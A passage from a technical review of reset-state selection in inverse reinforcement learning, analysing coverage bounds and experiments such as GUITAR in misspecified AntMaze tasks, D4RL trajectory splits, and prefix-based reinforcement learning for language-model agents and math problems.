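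GUITAR's theory uses the pool of expert and offline states, but in the maze and changed-body experiments below, it reset to offline states alone.

### Corollary 5.1: when offline data help

In 2024, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, judged offline data by how well they covered the expert's states. That is the wrong test for a learner that can't follow the expert. Corollary 5.1, which has the number 4.1 in the conference version, measures coverage of the best realizable policy instead:

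$$C_B = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi_B}(s)}$$

If $C_B$ is finite, adding offline data to the resets improves GUITAR's sample efficiency when

$$C_B\left(\epsilon_{\Pi} + \epsilon_{\Pi}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}}{N+M}}\right) \;<\; \epsilon_{\Pi} + \epsilon_{\Pi}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}}{N}}$$

The left side is the error bound with the offline data and the right side is the bound without them, so the benefit of a larger pool has to outweigh the penalty for covering $\pi^*$ imperfectly. As before, $C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}$ accounts for the number of policies and rewards, and $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ is the policy completeness error over the pooled states.

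The condition uses the same $\epsilon_{\Pi}$ on both sides, so it cancels unless it is zero:

$$C_B < \frac{1 + \sqrt{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}/N}}{1 + \sqrt{C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}}/(N+M)}}$$

With $C_{\Pi,\mathcal{R}} = 20$, the limits on $C_B$ are:

| Expert pairs | Offline pairs | $C_B$ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 1.03 |

These are strict limits. In the four-region maze, uniform resets had a coefficient of 1.6 for the expert, and offline data that covered $\pi^*$ equally well would exceed the limit in every row. As the number of demonstrations grows, the limit approaches 1, the smallest value $C_B$ can take, and no offline data would then qualify.

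Misspecification requires the opposite. If the learner has to take a different route, more demonstrations of the expert's route won't cover it. The inequality doesn't account for this because its right side has no coefficient for how well the expert's states cover $\pi^*$, which amounts to assuming that they cover it perfectly. The corollary gives a sufficient condition, and data that fail it may still be very useful. The corollary describes the benefit of offline data much better when demonstrations are scarce than when the learner cannot follow the expert's route.

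The proof sketch also adds a total-variation term that the statement leaves out. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. Such a term arises when a proof replaces an average over the expert's states with an average over the states of $\pi^*$. For any quantity $g$ between 0 and $H$,

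$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_E}}[g(s)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}[g(s)] + H \cdot \mathrm{TV}\left(d^{\pi_E}, d^{\pi^*}\right)$$

If the expert and $\pi^*$ visit entirely different states, the extra term is $H$, the largest value $g$ can have, and the bound becomes vacuous. A term that depends only on these two policies would cancel in a comparison between two sets of resets, but it would remain in any guarantee on the final policy. Comparing the learner with $\pi^*$ directly, as in the split above, avoids the extra term.

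### A blocked corridor

The strongest evidence for resets to $\pi^*$ comes from a version of AntMaze-Umaze in which the expert and the learner have to take different routes. The maze is a ring of eight cells around a central wall, with the start on the left and the goal on the right. A block in the lower left corner of the expert's maze forces the expert to take the top hallway, while the learner's maze has the block in the upper left corner, which leaves only the bottom hallway. The two routes can share only the start and the goal. The expert earns a reward of 1.0, and the learner can earn at most 0.9.

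Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained one policy in each maze and recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from each policy. They compared MM, FILTER and GUITAR with two behavioural cloning baselines, one trained only on the expert's data and the other on both datasets. In this experiment, GUITAR reset to states from the policy trained in the learner's maze.

FILTER and GUITAR always reset to their chosen states ($\alpha = 1$). None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods began with behavioural cloning, because the expert's actions would have misled the learner.

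The discriminator received only the ant's x-position, which measures its progress from left to right. With the full state, it could have distinguished the two routes by their y-positions and penalized the learner for using the bottom hallway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues chose this input because the goal is to finish the maze by either route. This choice required knowing in advance which differences from the expert were harmless. All three inverse reinforcement learning methods used the same input, so it doesn't explain the differences in their results.

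GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze over 10 random seeds and up to 1.25 million steps. The coverage argument explains why FILTER failed. Expert resets never place the learner in the bottom hallway, so $C^*$ is infinite. A learner that starts in the top hallway can practise walking to the goal from there, but it can't reach that hallway from the real start. The demonstrations pass through a corner that is solid wall in the learner's maze.

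MM trains from the right place but has to find the whole route. Its reward depends only on the x-position, which barely changes while the ant walks down to the bottom hallway, so the reward gives almost no guidance on the first part of the route. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor results to the difficulty of exploration, and note that inverse reinforcement learning can usually solve the ordinary Umaze.

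Cloning did poorly on all of their misspecified tasks. In this maze, adding the offline data gives the cloned policy contradictory examples, because the expert and the other policy leave the start in opposite directions.

### A 50-step time limit

In another version of Umaze, the expert solved the standard maze and the learner could follow the same route, but the learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, before it could get past the first hallway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues originally presented this limit as a stand-in for a safety constraint. For example, a person might demonstrate several kitchen tasks to a robot that has to stay away from the stove.

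The offline data came from the expert's own policy, with each run cut off at the limit. GUITAR therefore reset only to the part of the expert's route that the learner could reach, while FILTER reset to the whole route. The baselines were MM and the same two kinds of cloning, and the discriminator received the ant's full observation. Over five seeds and 250,000 steps, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER.

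Coverage helps explain why FILTER was slower here but failed outright in the blocked maze. The expert's data include the first hallway, so the coefficient for $\pi^*$ is finite. If a full demonstration took 200 steps, about a quarter of FILTER's resets would fall within the first 50, giving a coefficient of about 4. The remaining resets would place the learner in parts of the maze that it could never reach in a real attempt.

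Espinosa-Dice and colleagues observe that GUITAR's advantage grew with the severity of the misspecification. That trend comes from two experiments that also differ in the discriminator's input and the maze layout, so severity may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

### A learner with a different body

In the third setting, the expert and the learner had different bodies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used two MuJoCo locomotion tasks, Ant and Humanoid, and changed the learner's joint ranges and the dimensions of its body parts. The changes to the ant were:

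| Part | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Hip joints | −30° to 30° | −20° to 40° |
| Front ankles | 30° to 70° | 40° to 80° |
| Back ankles | −70° to −30° | −60° to −20° |
| Size of leg segments | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Expert resets are physically impossible here because the learner's body differs from the expert's, and placing the learner in an expert state would mean deforming the robot's rigid parts. The comparison therefore could not include FILTER, and covered GUITAR, MM and the two cloning baselines. GUITAR reset the learner to states from a policy trained in the learner's body. The expert and offline datasets each held 100,000 state-action pairs.

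Over five seeds and a million steps, GUITAR learned faster than MM on both tasks. There was also a speedup in an earlier version of the experiment, which used Walker2d in place of Ant. These results show that well-chosen resets help compared with the true start, but not whether they are better than expert resets, because this setting had no equivalent of expert resets.

### Offline data that already contain a solution

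Espinosa-Dice and colleagues state in a footnote that the offline data in all three settings came from the best realizable policy. For the blocked maze, they trained that policy by reinforcement learning in the learner's own maze. A practitioner who had that policy could use it and wouldn't need to imitate the expert.

GUITAR's advantage in the blocked maze therefore comes partly from extra information. Its starting states traced a working route to the goal, which neither MM nor FILTER was given. The cloning baseline that used these data was also trained on the expert's conflicting actions. The comparison didn't include a baseline that cloned only the offline policy, which would have helped show how much the learner still gained from practice.

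The experiments also tested the rule under almost perfect coverage, since $C^*$ is close to 1 when the resets come from $\pi^*$. Real play data might miss part of the route or consist mostly of states away from it. The results don't show how quickly the benefit would shrink as coverage got worse, or how well GUITAR would do with the pool of expert and offline states that its theory describes.

This objection is weaker for the time limit, because anyone who knows that episodes end after 50 steps can cut the expert's recordings there without first solving the learner's task. For a blocked route or a different body, the useful states have to come from a source other than the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested weaker offline data, from an expert that sometimes acted at random, but not in these misspecified settings.

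## Do resets to part of the expert's states work as well in a maze?

Resets to part of the expert's states can work as well as resets to all of them, but it depends on which part. In AntMaze-Large, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that a learner reset to states from the short demonstrations did about as well as one reset to states from all the demonstrations. A learner reset to states from the long demonstrations failed to solve the maze.

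The standard guarantee requires resets to cover every state that the comparison policy visits. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suspected that a learner needs much less practice in some of those states than in others. For example, a robot arm can move through empty space towards an object in many ways, but it has to be more precise once it makes contact.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues had already found an advantage for resets to part of the expert's route in a Umaze test with a 50-step limit, but the learner in that test could never reach the rest of the route. AntMaze-Large had no such restriction. They assume that the learner can represent the policy that produced the recordings, so that policy is the comparison policy.

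### Recordings of walks to many places

The demonstrations come from the D4RL benchmark, and many of them show a different task from the one the learner must perform. Fu and colleagues designed the maze data to test *stitching*, the ability to combine pieces of different demonstrations. For example, a learner given one demonstration from A to B and another from B to C should be able to work out a route from A to C.

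The ant therefore walks to many destinations, and even the hand-picked ones in the "play" data need not include the goal used for evaluation. *GoldenStart* (2026) describes the data as "undirected". The controller that made the recordings is an expert only in that it can usually reach the destination it is given, so a single recording may end far from the evaluation goal.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* classes the AntMaze datasets as medium or low quality. When Fu and colleagues tried ten learning methods on the first release of the datasets, eight of them, including behavioural cloning, scored zero on both Large datasets. The best method scored 15.8 on the play data and 14.9 on the diverse data, on a scale where 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score.

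Fu and colleagues also checked that the recordings contained enough information to solve the maze by plotting the ant's paths, which showed that it had walked through each corridor several times. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless calls the coverage narrow, because a planner chose every route by breadth-first search, which finds the path with the fewest cells. Both descriptions can be true, since the ant may visit every corridor but pass through each one in much the same way. Even a subset of the recordings could therefore provide reset states from most of the maze.

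### Where a recording ends

The experiment divides the recordings by length, so the result depends on what ends a recording. Fu and colleagues don't give a time limit for their data, and average lengths vary widely between versions:

- TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 7,141 episodes in the first release of the Large diverse data. With about a million steps in total, the average is 140 steps.
- The Farama Foundation's *Large-Play* page describes a later re-creation of the play data with 1,000 episodes and a million steps, an average of 1,000 steps each. An episode there continues after the ant reaches its goal.

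If the re-creation uses the usual limit of 1,000 steps, every episode runs to that limit, so a 500-step cutoff would put all of them in the long group.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used a different release, v2, so neither average can be used to determine how their data was split into trajectories. They also adapted code from Ren and colleagues that processes the D4RL recordings further before saving them as demonstrations. Repeating the experiment would require the same release and the same rules for separating trajectories.

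### Three sets of starting states

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared three sources of starting states for each of the two datasets:

- the full set of demonstrations
- the short-trajectory subset, with fewer than 500 steps per trajectory
- the long-trajectory subset, with 500 steps or more

The learner is called FILTER when it resets to the full set of expert states and GUITAR when it resets to a subset. Every practice episode began at a recorded state ($\alpha = 1$). The simulator placed the ant directly in that state instead of using a cloned policy to walk it there.

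The rest of the training used the full dataset in all three cases. Each learner was first trained on it by behavioural cloning for 10,000 steps, while the separate cloning baseline was trained for 500,000. The learners then practised for a million steps, with a discriminator update due every 5,000 steps, or about 200 updates per run. Each update compared the demonstrations with four of the learner's trajectories. All learners could observe the goal's position.

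All three learners had the same demonstrations to learn a reward from, so the long-trajectory learner can't have failed because its discriminator never received the short trajectories. The learned rewards could still become different as the learners' behaviour diverged.

The learner that succeeded with the short subset started its practice only from short trajectories, but the long ones still influenced its reward and initial policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the learner could do without the long demonstrations.

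The good results with full and short resets probably depended on using expert actions during training as well as on well-chosen starting points. The policy optimizer, TD3+BC, trains a policy to earn reward while keeping it close to recorded actions, and FILTER had scored zero in these mazes without expert data in its updates.

### Short trajectories matched the full set

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measured performance by the task's own reward, using 10 random seeds for each learner. According to the conference version of their paper, they added no random actions when evaluating learners on the diverse task. On the play task, they replaced the learner's action with a random one 5% of the time, or about 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

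| Starting states | Result |
|---|---|
| Full set | Solved the task |
| Short trajectories | About the same as the full set |
| Long trajectories | Did not solve the task |

These results appear as learning curves, with the comparison described in words and no final scores. Each curve shows the interquartile mean, which is the average of the runs left after dropping the best and worst quarters. This keeps a few unusual runs from dominating, but it can also hide failures. If eight of ten runs reached the goal every time and the other two never did, the interquartile mean would still be a perfect score. Two learners with matching curves could therefore differ in how often training fails.

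The difference between the short and long subsets is more reliable, because the learner solved the task with one and not the other. But it comes from only two divisions of the data. The 10 seeds vary the random choices in training but not the selection of trajectories, and both datasets come from the same maze layout and the same kind of controller.

The results support a weaker claim than the one Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first made. In an earlier version of the paper, they proposed that the best reset distribution in such tasks would be a subset of the expert's states. But resetting to the short trajectories took about as much interaction as resetting to the full set, and they later concluded that a subset can be "equally efficient".

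### Did the long trajectories do any harm?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that some subsets of the expert's states "adversely affect learning". The long subset clearly gave worse results than the full set, but it harmed learning only if the learner would have done better with no resets.

The plots in the conference version include behavioural cloning and MM, which always starts at the true start. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues don't discuss MM's scores in the text, and cite Swamy and colleagues and Ren and colleagues for its failure in this maze. If the learner can't solve the maze from the true start either, the long resets may have failed to help rather than caused harm. Showing harm would require a task that the learner can solve from the true start but not from the long trajectories.

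The full set is another reason for caution, because it contains all the long trajectories and still worked as well as the short subset. A practitioner who didn't know which demonstrations make good starting points would have done well here by using all of them.

### How much coverage did the short subset give up?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude from the short subset's success that full coverage of the comparison policy's states isn't necessary in practice. The strength of this evidence depends on how much coverage the short subset lost.

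In their earlier version, they describe a subset by turning the usual ratio upside down:

$$C_E = \max_s \frac{\rho(s)}{d^{\pi_E}(s)}$$

$C_E$ is finite whenever the expert visits every reset state, even if the resets leave out some of the expert's states. Suppose a subset contains a share $q$ of the recorded states and the learner draws from them evenly. Each of these states then has $1/q$ times its weight in the full set, so $C_E = 1/q$. If the short trajectories held 40% of the states, $C_E$ would be 2.5 for the short subset and about 1.7 for the long one. Here $C_E$ depends only on the size of the subset, so we can't use it to identify which states are useful.

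The concentrability coefficient has a different problem. If we count every recorded state separately, leaving out even one makes the coefficient infinite, so it is infinite for both subsets. This is too strict for the ant, which will almost never repeat a state exactly. Grouping similar states into regions gives a fairer measure.

Let $d_S$ and $d_L$ be the shares of time that the short and long trajectories spend in each region. The full distribution is $q\,d_S + (1-q)\,d_L$, and dividing it by each subset's own distribution gives

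$$C_{\text{short}} = q + (1-q)\max_s \frac{d_L(s)}{d_S(s)}, \qquad C_{\text{long}} = (1-q) + q\max_s \frac{d_S(s)}{d_L(s)}$$

Both are finite if each subset includes some states from every region. The following example uses invented numbers, with $q = 0.4$:

| Region | Short | Long | Full | Full ÷ short | Full ÷ long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the goals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
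| In between | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Near the goals | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The coefficients are 3.4 for the short subset and 1.8 for the long one. If the real data had this pattern, the standard bound would be tighter for the long subset, which is the one that failed. But the bound would also be finite for the short subset, so that subset's success wouldn't contradict the theory.

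The coverage maps that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues plotted show the short trajectories concentrated closer to the goals. Checking whether the short subset misses a region entirely would require counting its states in each part of the maze, preferably separated by the ant's posture and speed as well. Without those counts, the experiment is good evidence that resets don't need every recorded state, but weaker evidence that they can leave out whole regions.

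It is also unclear which policy's states the resets need to cover. The theory concerns the policy that made all the recordings, which walks to many destinations, but the evaluation rewards the learner for reaching one goal. A policy that walks straight to that goal visits only part of the maze, and the short trajectories might cover its route well even if they miss corridors elsewhere. Their success would then be an example of good coverage of the policy that matters for the score.

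### What else changes with trajectory length?

The experiment didn't directly test whether resets should start near the goal, though that is a natural reading of the result. The short subset consists of whole trajectories, so a 300-step trajectory contributes every state from its starting point to its destination. The last states of an 800-step trajectory may be just as close to a destination, but they are in the long subset because the whole trajectory exceeds the 500-step cutoff.

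How to interpret the failure depends on whether the long trajectories reached their destinations. Suppose they all did, and each lasted 800 steps. The last 200 steps would make up a quarter of the states, so about a quarter of the resets would still put the learner within 200 steps of a destination. If the long trajectories were mostly failed attempts, there might be almost no states that close to a destination.

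Failed runs may be longer than successful ones if a recording stops when the ant arrives, because a failed run continues to the time limit. In the Farama Foundation's re-creation, more than 80% of the runs succeed, and the rest fail because the ant flips over and can't get up. An ant that flipped at step 200 of a 1,000-step recording could contribute 800 states in which it was lying on its back. The v2 data may contain a different share of failures.

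Distance also affects episode length, since a farther destination takes longer to reach, but length alone is a poor measure of distance. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 1,154 episodes in the first release of the diverse Umaze data. With about a million steps in total, they average 867 steps, around six times the average for the diverse Large data. Umaze is the smallest maze, so its size doesn't explain the long episodes.

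The subsets may also contain different amounts of data. The number of states is unlikely to matter much by itself, because a million steps of practice in episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps would use only 1,000 to 10,000 resets, far fewer than the states in any large part of the dataset. The number of separate trajectories could matter more, because 20 long trajectories would hold at least 10,000 states but follow at most 20 routes.

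Additional comparisons could separate these possibilities:

| Possible difference | Why it may follow from length | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failed runs may last until the time limit | Use only runs that reached their destinations |
| Distance | Far destinations take longer to reach | Compare fast and slow runs between the same places |
| Variety | One subset may have fewer trajectories | Match the number of trajectories and states |
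| Position on the route | Short runs begin closer to their destinations | Compare the first and last 200 steps of the same runs |

The simplest control would be a random selection of trajectories the same size as the short subset. If it also matched the full set, the short trajectories wouldn't be special, and only the failure of the long ones would need explaining. If it did worse, length or something related to it would have helped the learner. Other cutoffs would also be useful, because a single division at 500 steps can't show whether performance falls gradually as trajectories get longer or drops sharply once most of the recordings are failed attempts.

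## What do experiments on other tasks show about where to reset?

Experiments on other tasks suggest that practicing from states along part of a good trajectory can be enough if the learner can also reach those states from the true start. In locomotion tasks, resets helped when the learner could reach useful states and made no visible difference when it couldn't. Language models have also learned to solve hard problems by starting from partial solutions. These experiments vary the starting points differently from the maze comparison of short and long demonstrations, and most use a known reward.

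### Locomotion when direct resets are unavailable

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on three simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Humanoid. Demonstrations were scarce and the learner couldn't start an episode in a chosen state, two constraints that are common with physical robots. Each learner received expert state-action pairs from part of a single trajectory, and only as many as MM, the version that starts at the true start, needed to learn.

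| Robot | Expert pairs | Share of a 1,000-step episode | Random actions in the offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 | 5% | 25% |
| Humanoid | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Hopper | 600 | 60% | 5% |

The offline data came from the expert's policy, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. FILTER brought the learner to its starting point with a policy cloned from the expert pairs, and GUITAR did so with a policy cloned from the expert and offline data together. Each roll-in lasted a random number of steps, up to the full horizon, before the learner took over.

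This makes the cloned policy's skill very important. If it falls over after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, only about one in 20 of the drawn handover times comes before the fall, and none can place the learner in the middle of a long walk. Even when the roll-in succeeds, reaching step 500 takes 500 steps in the environment, which a direct reset avoids.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used the cloned policy's score to estimate how well the resets covered the expert's states. Over five seeds, inverse reinforcement learning did better when this score was higher. On Humanoid, where cloning did poorly, neither kind of modified reset had an observable benefit.

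The score is a rough measure of coverage, because two cloned policies can earn the same reward with different gaits, and only one may pass through the expert's states. The trend also comes from just three robots with two cloned policies each. Still, the Humanoid result is what the coverage argument predicts, since a reset distribution that seems good in theory is of little use if the learner never reaches its states.

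The experiment also shows that offline data can help when demonstrations are limited, which the theory for unlimited demonstrations doesn't cover. A sample of 50 pairs may miss most of the expert's states, and recordings of slightly noisy expert behaviour can supply the missing ones. Recordings from a much weaker policy might help less.

### Using expert data without resets

Hybrid training keeps the same starting states and adds the expert's transitions to the policy's training data, which gives the learner examples of high-reward states it hasn't yet reached.

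When Ren and colleagues cut the number of locomotion demonstrations from 64 to five, their hybrid algorithm HyPE, which needs no resets, learned fastest among the model-free inverse reinforcement learning methods. HyPER, which resets inside a learned model of the environment, did poorly with five demonstrations. Ren and colleagues suspect that so few demonstrations made the model inaccurate.

Coverage still matters when the resets take place in a learned model, because a reset to a region is useful only if the model predicts correctly what happens there. For AntMaze-Large, Ren and colleagues plotted the states in samples of different sizes from the recordings. Samples of 10,000 and 25,000 had very little data in some regions, such as the bottom left corner, so they used 80,000 to train the initial model.

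They recommend FILTER when the learner can reset to any state, because it has a stronger guarantee on how much interaction with the environment it needs and can use demonstrations that don't record actions. HyPE's guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the environment and the functions that estimate value.

Expert replay buffers are a simple form of hybrid training. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, filled half of each training batch with expert transitions. They also tested a second change, which concerns how the learner estimates the value of the state that follows an expert action. Ordinarily, it bases this estimate on its own next action, which may be poor. The demonstration contains the expert's next action as well, so the modified estimate uses both:

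$$V(s') = \alpha \log\left( e^{Q(s', a_E)/\alpha} + e^{Q(s', a_L)/\alpha} \right)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, $a_L$ is the learner's, and $\alpha$ controls how smoothly the formula blends their values (it isn't FILTER's mixing probability). With $\alpha = 1$ and values of 5 for the expert's action and 2 for the learner's, the estimate is 5.05, so a good state still gets a high estimate when the learner's policy is weak.

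The table gives the number of iterations needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance, averaged over five seeds. Each iteration includes 5,000 steps of policy training.

| Robot | No expert data | Expert data in the buffer | Expert's next actions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

The expert's next actions made a large difference on every robot, but the buffer alone saved very little on HalfCheetah. Wu and Choudhury's corresponding figures for 90% of expert performance match those of Wu and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence for the buffer.

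The share of expert data in each batch also matters. An even split did better than using no expert data or only expert data, but shares of 25%, 50% and 75% did not rank consistently. Wu and Choudhury explain that a learner trained only on expert transitions has no data to correct inflated value estimates elsewhere, whereas training on its own failures corrects them.

A buffer alone doesn't remove the worst case, so Wu and colleagues propose *pessimism*, in which the learner gives low values to actions outside its data until it has evidence about them. If the expert always goes left, the learner gives going right a low value and doesn't have to search there. It continues to add its own episodes to the data, so it can still learn to recover from mistakes.

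### Starting near the goal and moving back

The remaining experiments use a known reward, usually a fixed check that the task is complete. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the discriminator changes during training and may score states near the goal wrongly. These experiments can therefore show how starting points affect the search for a good policy, but not how starting points interact with reward learning.

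Many of these experiments use a *reverse curriculum*, which starts the learner close to success and moves the start back as it improves. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to reverse curriculum generation (2017) and Backplay (2018). Reverse curriculum generation began near the goal and gradually moved the starting states farther away. Backplay moved the start backwards along a successful trajectory, so it didn't need random walks to find suitable states.

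HyPER applies a similar schedule inside its learned model. If training lasts $T$ iterations and the horizon is $H$, then at iteration $t$ it resets to expert states between steps

$$H\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad H\min\left(1,\; 1 - \frac{t}{T} + \kappa\right)$$

Ren and colleagues set the window's width, $\kappa$, to 0.05. With a horizon of 1,000, the learner starts between steps 500 and 550 halfway through training. Each window covers a small part of the route, and together they cover all of it. The window moves with the iteration count, whether or not the learner has mastered the current one.

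How much a reverse curriculum shortens the search for a goal depends on the environment. Suppose a learner moves forwards or backwards at random in a corridor, with a wall behind the start and the goal 100 steps ahead. It needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the goal from the start. If a reverse curriculum first places it 10 steps from the goal, it still needs 1,900 on average, because it often wanders back down the corridor. Once it has learned those 10 steps, it has to learn the 10 before them, and so on. If it needs one success per stage, the search over all ten stages also takes 10,000 steps on average, so the curriculum doesn't shorten it.

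A time limit changes this. If every episode ends after 1,000 steps, about 0.3% of episodes from the start reach the goal, compared with about 75% of those that begin 10 steps away from it. Irreversible mistakes have a similar effect, as in the 20-step tree, where one wrong turn ruins the episode. Starting near the goal therefore helps most when a random learner is unlikely to recover from its mistakes before the episode ends.

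The demonstration can also lead the learner to train on a poor route. Suppose it takes a 90-step detour and misses a 10-step shortcut beside the entrance. A learner that starts at the entrance may soon find the shortcut, but one trained with a reverse curriculum starts there last, after spending most of its training on the detour.

### A language-model agent that starts near the end

Du and colleagues applied a reverse curriculum to language-model agents, which choose actions in text and read the results. One of their benchmarks is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The state is the whole history of actions and observations, so a reset starts the agent partway through a recorded purchase.

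Software environments often allow such resets without a special tool for restoring states. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that replays saved actions to rebuild the code, the conversation and the tool outputs. The current model then continues from that state and is trained only on its own continuation, so it is not trained to copy the recording.

Du and colleagues train their agent in two stages:

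1. In the reverse stage, the agent starts near the end of a successful record. Once it succeeds reliably from there, the start moves back by a fixed number of actions. The stage ends when the agent can solve most training tasks from their original starts.
2. In the forward stage, the agent begins at the original start and chooses its own first actions. It then practises finishing the task from wherever those actions lead. The number of first actions grows over time.

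In both stages, a *paired advantage* separates the credit for reaching a good state from the credit for finishing the task. The agent samples $n = 8$ opening sequences and then tries two continuations from each distinct state $e$ that they reach. The share of successful continuations, $\hat V(e)$, estimates how promising that state is. Each opening receives the credit

$$A^{L}(e) = \hat V(e) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e'} m(e')\,\hat V(e')$$

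where $m(e')$ is the number of openings that end in state $e'$. For example, suppose six openings reach one product page, from which both continuations succeed, and two reach another page, from which only one succeeds. The average is $(6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5)/8 = 0.875$. Openings to the better page receive +0.125, and openings to the other receive −0.375. The agent then compares the two continuations from the weaker page with each other, giving +1 to the success and −1 to the failure.

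An ablation on WebShop used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reverse stage only | 68.8% |
| Reverse and forward stages | 74.7% |
| Both stages, paired advantage in the reverse stage | 76.6% |
| Both stages, paired advantage in both | 80.2% |

The forward stage added 5.9 percentage points. Du and colleagues say this is because the reverse stage is narrow, training the agent along the recorded route. Early in the reverse stage, a group of openings reached 4.08 distinct states on average. By the end, the average had fallen to 2.21, and in 46% of groups every opening led to the same state. The average rose to 6.68 early in the forward stage, though some of that rise may come from the longer openings, which give the agent more chances to diverge.

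The agent had therefore learned to complete the tasks from their original starts, but it still benefited from practice in states outside the records. Even when resets cover a successful trajectory, the learner may not practice in the states its own choices lead to.

The increase from 74.7% to 76.6% in the table is too small to mean much, because the full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three evaluations of one trained model. The gain from the forward stage is larger, but it would also include the effect of any additional training in that stage. Ordinary training from the original start with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, scored 56.8%, but that figure comes from earlier work and is a less controlled comparison than the ablation.

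### One short prefix can be enough

Experiments on math problems give a cleaner comparison between training with and without a helpful starting point. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a language model failed to solve in all 128 attempts. Training from the problem statement alone often gives no reward on such problems, so the model has nothing to learn from.

Their method gives the model a problem along with a prefix of a human solution and instructs it to continue from there. To choose the prefix, they test several evenly spaced lengths and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix. Each problem's prefix stays fixed, so the starting point never moves back toward the beginning of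 the solution as it would in a reverse curriculum.

Qu and colleagues also varied how many easy problems they mixed in. The table gives results on the hard training problems. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Training problems | Pass@1 without prefixes | Pass@1 with prefixes | Pass@16 without prefixes | Pass@16 with prefixes |
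|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

The prefixes helped in every mixture. With hard problems alone, they raised pass@16 much more than pass@1, which means the model could solve more of the problems at least occasionally. The prefixes also helped on problems outside the training set. When the model had trained on hard problems with prefixes, its pass@1 on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament rose from 31.0% to 37.8%.

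The easy problems seriously hurt training when there were no prefixes. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving behaviour that already earns reward and neglects behaviour that doesn't yet earn any. Resets may carry the same risk if many episodes begin where success is easy, because those episodes could dominate the policy's updates. The evidence is indirect, because the easy cases here were separate problems, not easier starting points for the same one.

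To explain why practice from one fixed prefix helps the model when the prefix is absent, Qu and colleagues propose that the prefix takes the model to states from which it can learn to finish. Once the model has learned this, an attempt from the beginning only has to reach one of those states or a similar one. This is easier for language models because they often restate earlier steps, check them and go back. An attempt that starts halfway through a solution can therefore include practice on the first half.

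They tested this explanation by instead telling the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems when it had the prefix, but what it learned transferred less well to problems without the prefix, where its pass@32 was lower than under the original instruction.

This is good evidence that a starting point's value depends both on what the learner can reach from the true start and on how easily it can finish. The evidence doesn't transfer directly to a walking robot, because the prefix appears in the model's instructions and the model can rework or ignore it. Qu and colleagues say their method does not perform hard resets. An ant placed in the middle of a maze has no description of how it got there and may never walk back through the first half.

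At least in this setting, the same prefixes, which the model couldn't produce on its own, were much more useful as places to start than as examples to imitate. Qu and colleagues trained another model by supervised learning on each prefix followed by a successful completion. It reached 5.1% on pass@1 and 24.5% on pass@16, below reinforcement learning with no prefixes.

### Why the easiest starting point may not be the best

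Revealing more of a solution makes it easier to finish but leaves less for the learner to work out. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyse this tradeoff mathematically in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*. They compare the solutions a model trains on with an ideal set of correct solutions that the model would have written entirely by itself.

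Their method reveals the first $t$ tokens (short pieces of text) of a correct reference solution $r$ and lets the model continue. If the result is correct, the model trains on it. Otherwise it trains on the reference. The distance between the resulting distribution of solutions, $Q_t$, and the ideal distribution, $\nu$, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, \nu) = \log\frac{p}{\pi(r)} - d_t S_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t)$$

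- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.
- $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem without help, and $\pi(r)$ is the probability that it writes exactly the reference solution.
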